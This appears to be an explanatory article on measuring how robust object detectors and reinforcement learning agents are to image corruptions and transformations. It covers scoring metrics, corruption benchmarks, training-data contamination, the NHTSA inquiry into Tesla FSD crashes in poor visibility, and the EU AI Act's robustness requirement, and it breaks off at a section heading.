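# Robustness of object detectors and reinforcement learning agents to input transformations

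## What does it mean to test a vision system by transforming its input?

Computer vision systems turn images into something a program can use, such as a label, a list of objects or a movement of a robot arm. Developers usually test these systems on images much like the ones used to train them. In real use, fog, low light, dirty lenses and slightly crooked mountings also affect the images. Developers can easily imitate such changes in software by blurring or rotating a test image by a known amount, running the system again and comparing the scores. If the score drops only slightly, the system is robust to that change.

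Researchers standardised this method on image classifiers, which give one label per picture. It needs rethinking for object detectors and reinforcement learning agents. A detector returns a set of labelled boxes, so it can go wrong in more ways than a classifier can. An agent returns actions, which determine the images it receives next.

### Boxes and how to score them

Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe the competition that shaped the detection task in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. For each of twenty classes, such as dog, bus and bottle, a detector had to predict a box around every instance in the image and give each box a confidence score. The detector receives no count of the objects in the image. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class, draw an inaccurate box, or report the same object twice.

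Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object's box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the detector found.

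Suppose an image contains two cars, A and B, each with a true box of 100 by 100 pixels. A detector returns three boxes of that size, all labelled "car". The scorer goes through them in order of confidence:

| Box | Confidence | Where it lies | IoU | Verdict at 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | car A, 20 pixels too far right | 0.67 | correct | 1/1 | 1/2 |
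| 2 | 0.8 | car A again, 30 pixels too low | 0.54 | false, a duplicate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | car B, 10 pixels too far right | 0.82 | correct | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Box 1 shares 8,000 pixels with the true box, and the two together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. Box 2 also overlaps car A well enough, but box 1 is already matched to that car, so box 2 counts as a false detection. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* counts five detections of one object as one correct detection and four false ones.

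Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By the usual convention, the precision at any recall level is the highest precision the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. In the example, precision is 1 over the first half of the recall axis and 2/3 over the second half, so AP is 0.83. This is called AP50 because the IoU threshold is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, only box 3 still counts as correct, and AP falls to 0.17. The scoring rule of COCO, a large detection dataset of everyday scenes, averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which gives 0.38 for the same three boxes. With several classes, the scorer computes AP for each class and takes the mean.

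An AP score depends heavily on the dataset's convention for computing it. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019), which extended the transformation method to detectors, reports AP50 on PASCAL images and the stricter averaged AP on COCO. It summarises a detector's results by mean performance under corruption (mPC) and by mPC divided by performance on clean images (rPC).

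AP also uses confidence only to rank the boxes. If fog halved every confidence score in the example, AP would stay at 0.83, as long as the scorer still accepted the low-scoring boxes. But a car that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 would then have none left.

### Agents, actions and rewards

A reinforcement learning agent works in a loop. It receives an observation (here, one or several images) and picks an action. The environment, which may be a game, a simulator or the physical world, answers with a number called the reward and with the next observation. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formalism. A policy π is the rule that maps observations to probabilities over actions. The return is the reward that the agent accumulates:

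G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of three steps gives a return of 2.71. Robustness tests mostly use the undiscounted total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish), averaged over many episodes.

Many agents contain an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. During training, the critic's estimates guide which actions the actor learns to prefer, so an error in the critic spreads to the actor. After training, the actor can choose actions without the critic.

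A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, which is why many agents receive the last few frames stacked together. Shifting every frame in the stack four pixels to the left looks like a slightly misplaced camera, while shifting each frame by a different amount looks like motion.

The larger difference from testing a detector is that an agent's actions affect what it sees next. A detector receives the same 5,000 test images regardless of its predictions, but an agent that takes one wrong turn in the fog sees different images from then on, perhaps of places it never visited in training, so the tester can't corrupt a fixed set of images in advance. Instead, the tester has to transform each observation before it reaches the agent and run whole episodes.

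### Transformations, and what should happen to the output

A transformation T is a function with a set strength s that turns an image x into an altered image T(x). Photometric transformations change colours, light or texture and leave every object where it was; adding s to every pixel value to brighten the picture is about the simplest. Geometric transformations move pixels. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, worked with one that rotates an image by an angle θ around its centre and then shifts it by (δu, δv). The pixel at position (u, v) goes to

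u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

With θ = 30° and a sideways shift of 24 pixels, a pixel 100 to the right of the centre moves to (110.6, 50). There is no pixel at 110.6, so the software interpolates between neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image slightly. The rotation also leaves empty corners, which the experimenter fills with black or a reflection of the image. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a classifier with one kind of filling and tested it with the other, its accuracy dropped significantly.

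A corruption is a transformation that imitates a loss of image quality, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Most corruptions are photometric, but the standard list also includes elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions.

To say whether a system handled a transformation well, one needs to know what its output ought to have been. Write f for the system. Two conditions cover most cases:

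- Invariance: f(T(x)) = f(x). The output stays the same.
- Equivariance: f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)). The output changes in step with the input, through a matching transformation T′.

Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks*, note that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which T′ leaves the output unchanged. They also work out which condition each vision task needs. A classifier should be invariant, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog after it is shifted to the left.

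A detector's class labels should be invariant and its boxes should be equivariant. If the image moves 24 pixels to the right, for example, every box should move by the same amount and keep its label. Under a purely photometric change, the boxes should not move, so the tester can reuse the original annotations. Rotation is harder to handle because an upright rectangle turned by 30° is no longer upright. Ordinary detectors return only upright boxes, so they cannot be exactly equivariant under such a rotation. Gerken and colleagues instead describe each box by a corner and two side vectors, so that it can turn with its object.

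The form of T′ depends on how the boxes are written down. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) lists formats that store pixel coordinates and one that stores fractions of the image's width and height. Doubling the size of the whole image doubles the correct box's pixel coordinates but doesn't change the fractions.

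For an agent, the right condition depends on what the altered image implies about the world. Echchahed and Castro ask for invariance to noise, to distractions and to those geometric transformations "that do not alter the true underlying state". A driving agent should steer the same way when the sky turns a different grey or the image shifts by two pixels. If the image is mirrored, a left bend becomes a right bend and the steering has to flip too, which is equivariance. The critic's estimate should stay the same if the mirrored road is just as easy to drive, so the actor and critic of one agent can need different conditions under the same transformation.

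Both conditions are useful only up to a limit. A detector of red traffic lights that was invariant to every change of colour would be useless, and in dense enough fog the objects no longer appear in the image. A transformation is a fair test only while the right answer still holds, and the person who sets s decides where that limit is.

The new output can be compared with either the true label or the original output. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) use both comparisons in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They define corruption robustness as the probability that f(T(x)) equals the true label, and perturbation robustness as the probability that f(T(x)) equals f(x). A system that gives the same wrong label before and after the transformation can therefore score perfectly on perturbation robustness. They measured perturbation robustness on short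 sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18, a standard network of the time, changed its top label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the only change was a gradual rescaling.

### One operation, three uses

The same rotation can be used to test a vision system, train it or attack it, and people often use the word "robustness" for all three without distinguishing them.

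A test picks the transformation from a fixed list or at random, without regard to the model, and the result is an average over conditions. In data augmentation, the system also trains on transformed copies of its training images, in the hope that it learns the invariance from examples. For an agent, the extra variation can make the critic's learning unstable. In an attack, a search procedure looks for the strength and direction that do the most damage to one particular model on one particular image, and the result is a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the difference between testing and attacking as an expectation over corruptions against a minimum over all small changes within a size limit.

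Engstrom and colleagues ran all three with the rotation and shift described above, on a ResNet-50 classifier and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They allowed up to 30° of rotation and 24 pixels of shift in each direction. For the attack they tried a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles, 775 combinations per image, and counted the image as lost if any of them fooled the network. The networks are old and the numbers are history, but the pattern is instructive:

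| Training | Clean accuracy | Random transformation | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Augmented with random transformations | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Trained on the worst of 10 random draws | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

In the top row, the same operation lowers the network's score by 13 points when the angle is chosen at random and by 45 when the worst angle is chosen. Augmentation raises the random-test score by 5 points and barely changes the worst case. It also lowers the score on clean images by 10 points, probably because every training image had been rotated or shifted, so the network was rarely trained on an upright one. The last row shows the result of including a small attack in the training loop. For each image, the attack sampled ten transformations and the network trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six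 times slower.

A search that misses the most damaging transformations also overestimates worst-case accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues replaced the grid with a search that follows the model's gradient, they measured 63.1% accuracy for the standard network, but trying just ten random transformations per image lowered it to 47.8%. The gradient search alone would have made the network look about twice as robust as the grid search had shown it to be.

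### The ImageNet-C template

Most later benchmarks for detectors copy the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. They fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

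Each corruption has five severity levels, from barely visible to strong enough to ruin the image, for a total of 75 test conditions. Where possible, the generator also varies the corruption within a level, so no two images get the same fog pattern.

Severity 3 fog and severity 3 brightness are not equally hard, so harsher corruptions would dominate a plain average of the error rates. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

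That improvement mainly reflects ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean images, where its error was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. The relative version of the score subtracts each network's clean error first, so it compares only the error that corruption adds. On that measure ResNet-50 got 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of better architectures had raised accuracy on corrupted images mainly by raising accuracy in general. Every later benchmark has to deal with this ambiguity between robustness and general accuracy.

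### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

Researchers using the template must not train their models on the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a method before the final test. Michaelis and colleagues repeat the rule for detectors.

Networks can master a distortion without becoming robust in any wider sense. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images in 16 classes. Each network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which looks much the same to a person. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one type of noise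 left out, reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing type, where chance was about 6% and a network trained on that type alone scored above 70%. If the test corruptions were in the training set, a high score would therefore be little evidence of robustness to a new corruption, such as another kind of bad weather.

Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training may not be enough, though. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained small classifiers on images made by overlaying several shifted or rotated copies of the original. The training included no blur, but the networks improved markedly on motion blur because overlaid shifted copies resemble it. Colour changes gave no such gain. They then measured, for 512 augmentation schemes, the distance in a network's feature space between each test corruption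 and the nearest augmented sample. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a correlation above 0.6 with the error rate. They also built a new set of corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals. Methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new set, though some still beat the baseline.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it assumes a model has no prior knowledge of a corruption even when it encounters the same one repeatedly. A vision system operating in fog for a week, for example, has plenty of time to adapt. This is a fair point about deployment, but it calls for a second test that allows adaptation and does not justify training on the corruptions used in the first.

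A more serious problem is that it has become hard to keep the test corruptions out of the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images scraped from the web, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur, weather effects and compression of ImageNet-C. A model trained on such data has been trained on the test corruptions, even if nobody intended it, and scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off among recent models. Li and colleagues replaced these corruptions with six deliberately strange distortions, including mosaics of unrelated pictures and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Models' scores spread out again on these distortions, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers. The new test is less realistic, since no camera produces a mosaic of unrelated pictures. Detectors and robot policies have the same problem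 when they start from a network trained on web images, because a developer can keep fog out of the driving data without knowing how much fog was in the web images.

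## Why does it matter when altered images make these systems fail?

Fog, glare and dust also affect the cameras of cars already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It uses only cameras to detect what lies ahead. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 because of crashes in poor visibility.

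### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In November 2023, a Tesla with FSD switched on struck and killed a pedestrian. Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) reported that the car was a 2021 Model Y and that the crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona. The crash was one of four that led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. In all four, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the car had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or something similar reduced visibility.

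On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage of a US defect investigation. By then it had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754, now including models up to 2026. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

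In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

Between 2024 and 2026 the agency also changed its description of the problem. It first investigated whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. The 2026 documents concern the "degradation detection system", software that has to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Thick dust blocks any camera's view, so much depends on whether the software detects the problem in time. A score such as mPC doesn't measure this, because a detector can score well or badly without identifying an image as degraded.

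Tesla introduced this software in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

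The agency followed up on 2 July 2026 with a letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), containing 24 requests. In one, it asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in strength, Tesla has to give the fog density or visibility range for each distance. This resembles a corruption benchmark with severity levels, except that the results are in metres. The agency also asks how much time passes between an obscured view, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the handover to the driver.

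The agency also asked why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and about "direct photon counting", a technique that Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It asked Tesla to account for public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he wrote in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

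The agency was still treating the defect as alleged when it sent the letter, which Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, the agency may find no defect and close the case, or find one and force a recall or require other action.

Nine crashes do not give a crash rate, because the number of miles FSD has driven in fog or glare is missing. The mileage requested in the July letter is broken down by month and driving mode, but not by weather. The documents also don't compare FSD with human drivers, who crash in fog too. The count may be too low, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. Crash reports also can't show what the software would have done on the same road in clear air, but controlled transformations are useful for making that comparison.

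### What happens after a detector misses an object

A classifier that mistakes a dog for a wolf still returns a label, but a detector that misses a lorry returns the same list of objects as it would for a clear road. The rest of the system cannot distinguish the two cases from the list alone.

In a driving system built from separate modules, a tracker links the boxes that the detector draws around objects in successive frames and estimates each object's speed. A predictor then estimates where the objects will go, and a planner chooses a speed and a path. If the detector misses an object, the object gets no track or predicted path, so the planner treats its place on the road as free. A network that maps images directly to steering and braking doesn't need boxes, but it still can't brake for a vehicle that its features don't represent.

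A late detection can do as much harm as a missed one. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The system takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. If the detector finds the lorry at 150 metres, the car can stop in time. If fog cuts that distance to 60 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 19 metres per second, or 68 km/h. If the system alerts the driver at 60 metres instead of braking, and the driver needs two seconds to respond, the car reaches the lorry at full speed. This is why the agency asked for distances and time intervals.

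Inaccurate boxes cause subtler problems. Some systems estimate an object's distance by multiplying the camera's focal length in pixels by the object's real height, then dividing by the height of its box in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall whose box is 30 pixels high is 50 metres away. If blur makes the detector draw the box 36 pixels high with the same width, the estimate drops to about 42 metres. The IoU between the two boxes is still 0.83, so the blurred detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and even at 0.75. If the error comes and goes between frames, the car ahead seems to jump back and forth by about 8 metres, and the tracker has to smooth out the jumps.

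Corruption can also make a detector draw boxes around objects that aren't there. If a patch of glare looks like a vehicle, the car may brake for nothing, which is dangerous with traffic behind. Developers can suppress such false alarms by raising the confidence required to keep a box, but this may also remove the box around a real car in fog, because its faint outline produces low confidence. In its July letter, the agency asks Tesla for every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and false braking in poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real hazards.

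### What happens after an agent acts on an altered image

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so a single mistake can have lasting effects. If an altered image makes a robot arm misjudge a cup's position by two centimetres, the arm may knock the cup over, and every later image then shows an overturned cup. If the training episodes contained few overturned cups, the agent is less prepared for these images than it was for the altered one.

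Errors can also accumulate over an episode when an agent drives a car. At 20 metres per second, a steering error of one degree moves the car sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. After three seconds, the car is about a metre off course and its camera sees the lane from an unfamiliar position. A good policy can stop this drift, because the next image also shows that the car is off course, and the policy steers back. The same loss of image quality may therefore end one agent's episode and do no harm to another agent.

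An agent can also reduce the damage by acting differently. In the example with the lorry, fog cut the detection distance to 60 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second instead of 30 needs only about 43 metres to stop, so it stops in time with the same detector and the same fog. Careful human drivers slow down in fog, but an image benchmark cannot reward this. A policy has to register the fog in some form before it can slow down, which is another reason why detecting degraded images matters.

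Regardless of how Tesla trained it, FSD acts in the same kind of loop as a reinforcement learning agent, though NHTSA's documents do not describe it as one. A car that keeps its speed as it enters a dust cloud has less time for each later decision.

### Do many frames and several sensors make up for it?

Most of the benchmarks score performance on single images, but hardly any deployed system relies on just one. A car's camera delivers many frames per second, trackers can keep following an object that the detector misses for a few frames, and many vehicles also have radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A detector that loses a third of its accuracy on foggy photographs may therefore lose very little when used in a car. Presenting a drop in AP as a crash rate overstates the danger.

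How far the extra frames help depends on whether the errors are independent. Take a detector that misses the vehicle ahead in 40% of foggy frames. If each miss is a separate piece of bad luck, the chance of missing the vehicle in five frames running is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose that in one foggy scene out of five the vehicle is too faint to detect in any frame, and that in the other four scenes the detector misses it in 25% of frames. The average over single frames is again 40%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, but the chance of a long run of misses is very different:

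| Frames in a row | Missed in all, if errors are independent | Missed in all, if one scene in five is hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but real haze is much closer to the last column. A fog bank, a low sun or a dirty lens affects every frame for seconds or minutes, and a crooked camera mounting affects every frame until someone fixes it, so more frames of the same fog add little information. But the sensor noise in a dark image is largely new in every frame, so the objection holds up well in that case.

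The usual way of generating corruptions can make errors in video look more independent than they would be on a real road. The ImageNet-C generator creates a new fog pattern for every image. If a tester applies it to a video frame by frame, the fog changes completely many times per second, and an object hidden in one frame may be visible in the next. A fairer test keeps the fog consistent from frame to frame and measures how long an object stays undetected.

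Adding a second kind of sensor helps more than adding a second frame, as long as the same conditions do not disable both sensors. Radar uses much longer wavelengths than a camera and loses far less signal in fog and dust. If a radar missed the vehicle 5% of the time regardless of fog, the chance of missing it over five frames would fall from 20% with the camera alone to 1% with both sensors. The system still needs a rule for when the sensors disagree, and a designer who worries about false braking may let high-confidence camera output override the radar even when the camera is blinded.

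FSD has no such second sensor, because Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone. The stream of frames did not prevent the crashes the agency described either. FSD lost track of the lead vehicle or never detected it, and gave warnings too late or not at all. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read benchmark losses as accident statistics, but it offers little reassurance about a camera-only system when the conditions persist.

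### What the law requires

When the agency opened its case, the United States had no federal regulations specifically for autonomous vehicles, Fortune reported, although such vehicles had to meet broader safety rules. An investigation like this one starts after crashes have happened, whereas the European Union has put a robustness requirement into law in advance.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, which plausibly include fog in a camera image. Developers may meet this requirement through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. They must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to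 measure it, in the instructions for use. The article covers inputs that an attacker has designed to cause mistakes under cybersecurity, separating attacks from ordinary disturbances much as researchers do.

Article 15 covers AI systems on a list of high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic management. It also covers AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval rules, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it adopts further rules there.

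As adopted, the Act set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for the regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates that apply are in the current consolidated text.

The article specifies no corruptions, severity levels or minimum score, so technical standards and developers have to define what counts as "appropriate". For a detector, that begins with choosing how to score its boxes on altered images.

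## How is a detector scored on transformed images?

A corruption benchmark gives a detector one AP score for each kind and strength of corruption. The tester has to condense these dozens of scores into one or two numbers that people can compare. Michaelis and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019, and benchmarks from 2026 still use it.

### From 75 scores to two

The tester uses software to apply each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five severities, to every image in a labelled test set. This makes 75 altered copies of the set, or 375,000 images for a set the size of COCO's 5,000 validation images. Michaelis and colleagues adapted the ImageNet-C generators to images of any size, and developers can run them with the toolbox described in MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*.

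The detector then processes every copy without retraining. If P(c, s) is its AP under corruption c at severity s, the two summary scores are

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

mPC is the plain average of the 75 scores, and rPC is mPC as a fraction of the clean score. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC, but every submission must also include the clean score and rPC.

Most detectors resize an image before processing it, so the result can depend on whether the tester adds noise before or after resizing. Halving an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels also halves the typical size of independent noise already in the image. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) used different orders for different datasets, and gives this as a possible reason why noise was more disruptive on COCO.

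Running a detector on 375,000 images takes time. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster design called round-robin assignment, in which each image gets only one corruption at one severity. The resulting score doesn't estimate mPC, because AP is computed from a single ranking of the boxes from all images. If fog lowered every confidence score equally, AP wouldn't change on a test set containing only foggy images. In a mixed set, however, the fog would push correct boxes from foggy images below false boxes from clearer ones, and AP would fall.

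Two scores that are both called mPC (mean performance under corruption) may be different averages. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for infrared detectors, reports mPC at severity 5 on one dataset and at severity 2 on another.

### What mPC and rPC leave out

The two scores can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector called Faster R-CNN once on ordinary COCO photographs and once on copies repainted in the styles of random paintings:

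| Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Repainted photographs | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |

The detector trained on repainted images scores 15 points higher on rPC than the other detector. Corruption lowers its AP by only 7.4 points, against 18.1 for the other, but its AP on clean images is much lower to begin with. Its average AP on corrupted images is also lower, so on these averages the other detector is the better choice for any mix of clean and corrupted images.

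A high rPC can also come from high clean accuracy. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone of Faster R-CNN with a much larger one raised clean AP from 36.3 to 41.3 and mPC from 18.2 to 23.4. Both versions lost about 18 points under corruption, but rPC, which divides the two scores, rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. Researchers can separate robustness from general accuracy by using effective robustness, which compares a model's score with the one its clean accuracy would predict.

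mPC alone doesn't show how much of a score comes from clean accuracy, and it also conceals the spread between conditions. A detector with an AP of 20 under every corruption has the same mPC as one that scores 30 under ten corruptions and 0 under the other five. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate one sensor's reading from others, therefore reports a worst-case measure next to mPC and rPC, so that a good average can't conceal an early collapse in the weakest case.

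Another problem is that mPC weights every corruption equally. Noise makes up a fifth of the score because the list contains three kinds of it, and fog makes up a fifteenth, regardless of how common either is where a particular camera is used. Of the conditions in the Tesla crashes, the standard list includes only fog, not sun glare or airborne dust. mPC also lacks the AlexNet normalisation that ImageNet-C uses to balance hard and easy corruptions, so a corruption that reduces every detector to nearly zero lowers all the mPC scores but hardly affects the ranking.

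Small differences in either score may be due to chance. Cascade R-CNN, a more elaborate relative of Faster R-CNN, has a higher mPC (20.1 against 18.2) and a lower rPC (49.7% against 50.2%), but half a point is weak evidence of a real difference. A tester can check by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples of the test images, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score on each. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) drew 1,000 such samples in *AegisBench* to get error ranges for detectors that look for missing people in drone images.

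### Scoring the detector as people would use it

AP is calculated from boxes at every confidence level, but a search team has to choose one threshold before the drone takes off. For each detector, Vinaykumar and Kamasani picked the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on clean validation images. They kept that threshold for every corruption and reported recall, the share of people found. Choosing a new threshold for each corruption would have made the detectors look better than they would perform in use, since nobody can do that during a mission. A fixed threshold can also exaggerate a failure, so they also reported AP50.

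They also separated missed people from badly placed boxes. For each person a detector found in both the clean and the corrupted image, they computed the IoU between the two boxes. The boxes in the corrupted images mostly stayed on the person, so the main failure was missing the person entirely, which an operator can't tell from an empty scene.

That makes a warning about bad images valuable, and the warning has to be scored separately. In a companion paper, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), Becker's group added a small network that turns a detector's internal features into a vector describing image quality. The further this vector points away from the typical vector of clean images, the higher the image's degradation score. The group measured the warning by AUROC, the probability that a random degraded image gets a higher degradation score than a random clean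 one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score separated clean and degraded images well, including in tests with real fog, snow and rain. A high AUROC means that the system could raise an alarm about degraded images, not that the detector still works on them.

### When the true boxes have to move

The tester can reuse the original ground-truth boxes for images with added fog or noise, but must apply any geometric transformation to the boxes as well as the image before computing AP. If a shift pushes part of an object out of the frame, the tester has to cut the box at the edge and decide how much of the object must remain for it to count. The tester can then report the average AP over the shifts or the best and worst AP.

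Rotation causes a further problem, because a box doesn't record the shape of the object inside it. Suppose an elliptical object fills a box of width w = 100 and height h = 40, and the image turns by θ = 10°. The usual shortcut is to rotate the four corners of the old box and draw an upright box around them:

width = w cos θ + h sin θ = 105
height = w sin θ + h cos θ = 57

The ellipse doesn't reach into those corners. The tight upright box around it is smaller:

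width = √(w² cos² θ + h² sin² θ) = 99
height = √(w² sin² θ + h² cos² θ) = 43

A perfect detector returns the tight box, and the scorer compares it with the loose one. The tight box lies inside the loose one, so their IoU is the ratio of their areas, about 0.71. The detection counts as correct at the five COCO thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70 and as wrong at the five from 0.75 to 0.95. If every object were like this one, a perfect detector would get an averaged AP of 0.5, even though its AP50 would be 1.

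| Rotation | Loose box | Tight box | IoU | COCO thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 102 × 45 | 100 × 40 | 0.87 | 8 of 10 |
| 5° | 103 × 49 | 100 × 41 | 0.81 | 7 of 10 |
| 10° | 105 × 57 | 99 × 43 | 0.71 | 5 of 10 |
| 20° | 108 × 72 | 95 × 51 | 0.62 | 3 of 10 |
| 30° | 107 × 85 | 89 × 61 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |

A tester who used the loose boxes would see AP fall steadily as the rotation angle increases and might blame the detector for the drop. The problem disappears at 90° because the rotated box is upright again.

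Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, found that most of the popular software for rotating training images uses the loose box. This box always contains the whole object, but AP depends on overlap rather than containment. They searched for the shape whose rotated box overlaps best, on average, with the boxes of many random shapes, and the search converged on an ellipse. The box used in training also affects AP. On COCO images rotated by about 10°, RetinaNet, another standard detector of the time, reached an AP of 36.8 when trained with ellipse boxes, compared with 28.4 when trained with loose boxes.

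To test these detectors fairly, Kalra and colleagues used COCO's segmentation masks, which mark each object's pixels. Rotating a mask and drawing a new tight box around it gives the correct box at any angle. However, many datasets lack complete masks, and *From Horizontal to Rotated* (2026) cites a common estimate that a mask takes about 15 times as much labelling effort as a box.

*From Horizontal to Rotated* instead re-annotated a whole dataset of aerial and satellite images by hand with rotated boxes, which can turn with the image. This works only for detectors that also return rotated boxes. For an ordinary detector, the tester would still have to draw an upright box around the rotated one, and that box would again be loose. Without masks, the tester can have people draw new upright boxes on the rotated images, use the ellipse as an approximation, or rotate the images only by quarter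 turns.

The standard corruption benchmark has a milder version of the same fault. Its elastic distortion moves pixels but leaves the true boxes where they were. Becker and colleagues warn that the measured drop in performance then reflects both the damage to the image and the mismatch between image and boxes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani avoided this in their simulated floods by limiting the ripples to about 1.4 pixels on a frame 4,000 pixels wide.

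### Severity 3 is not a fixed strength

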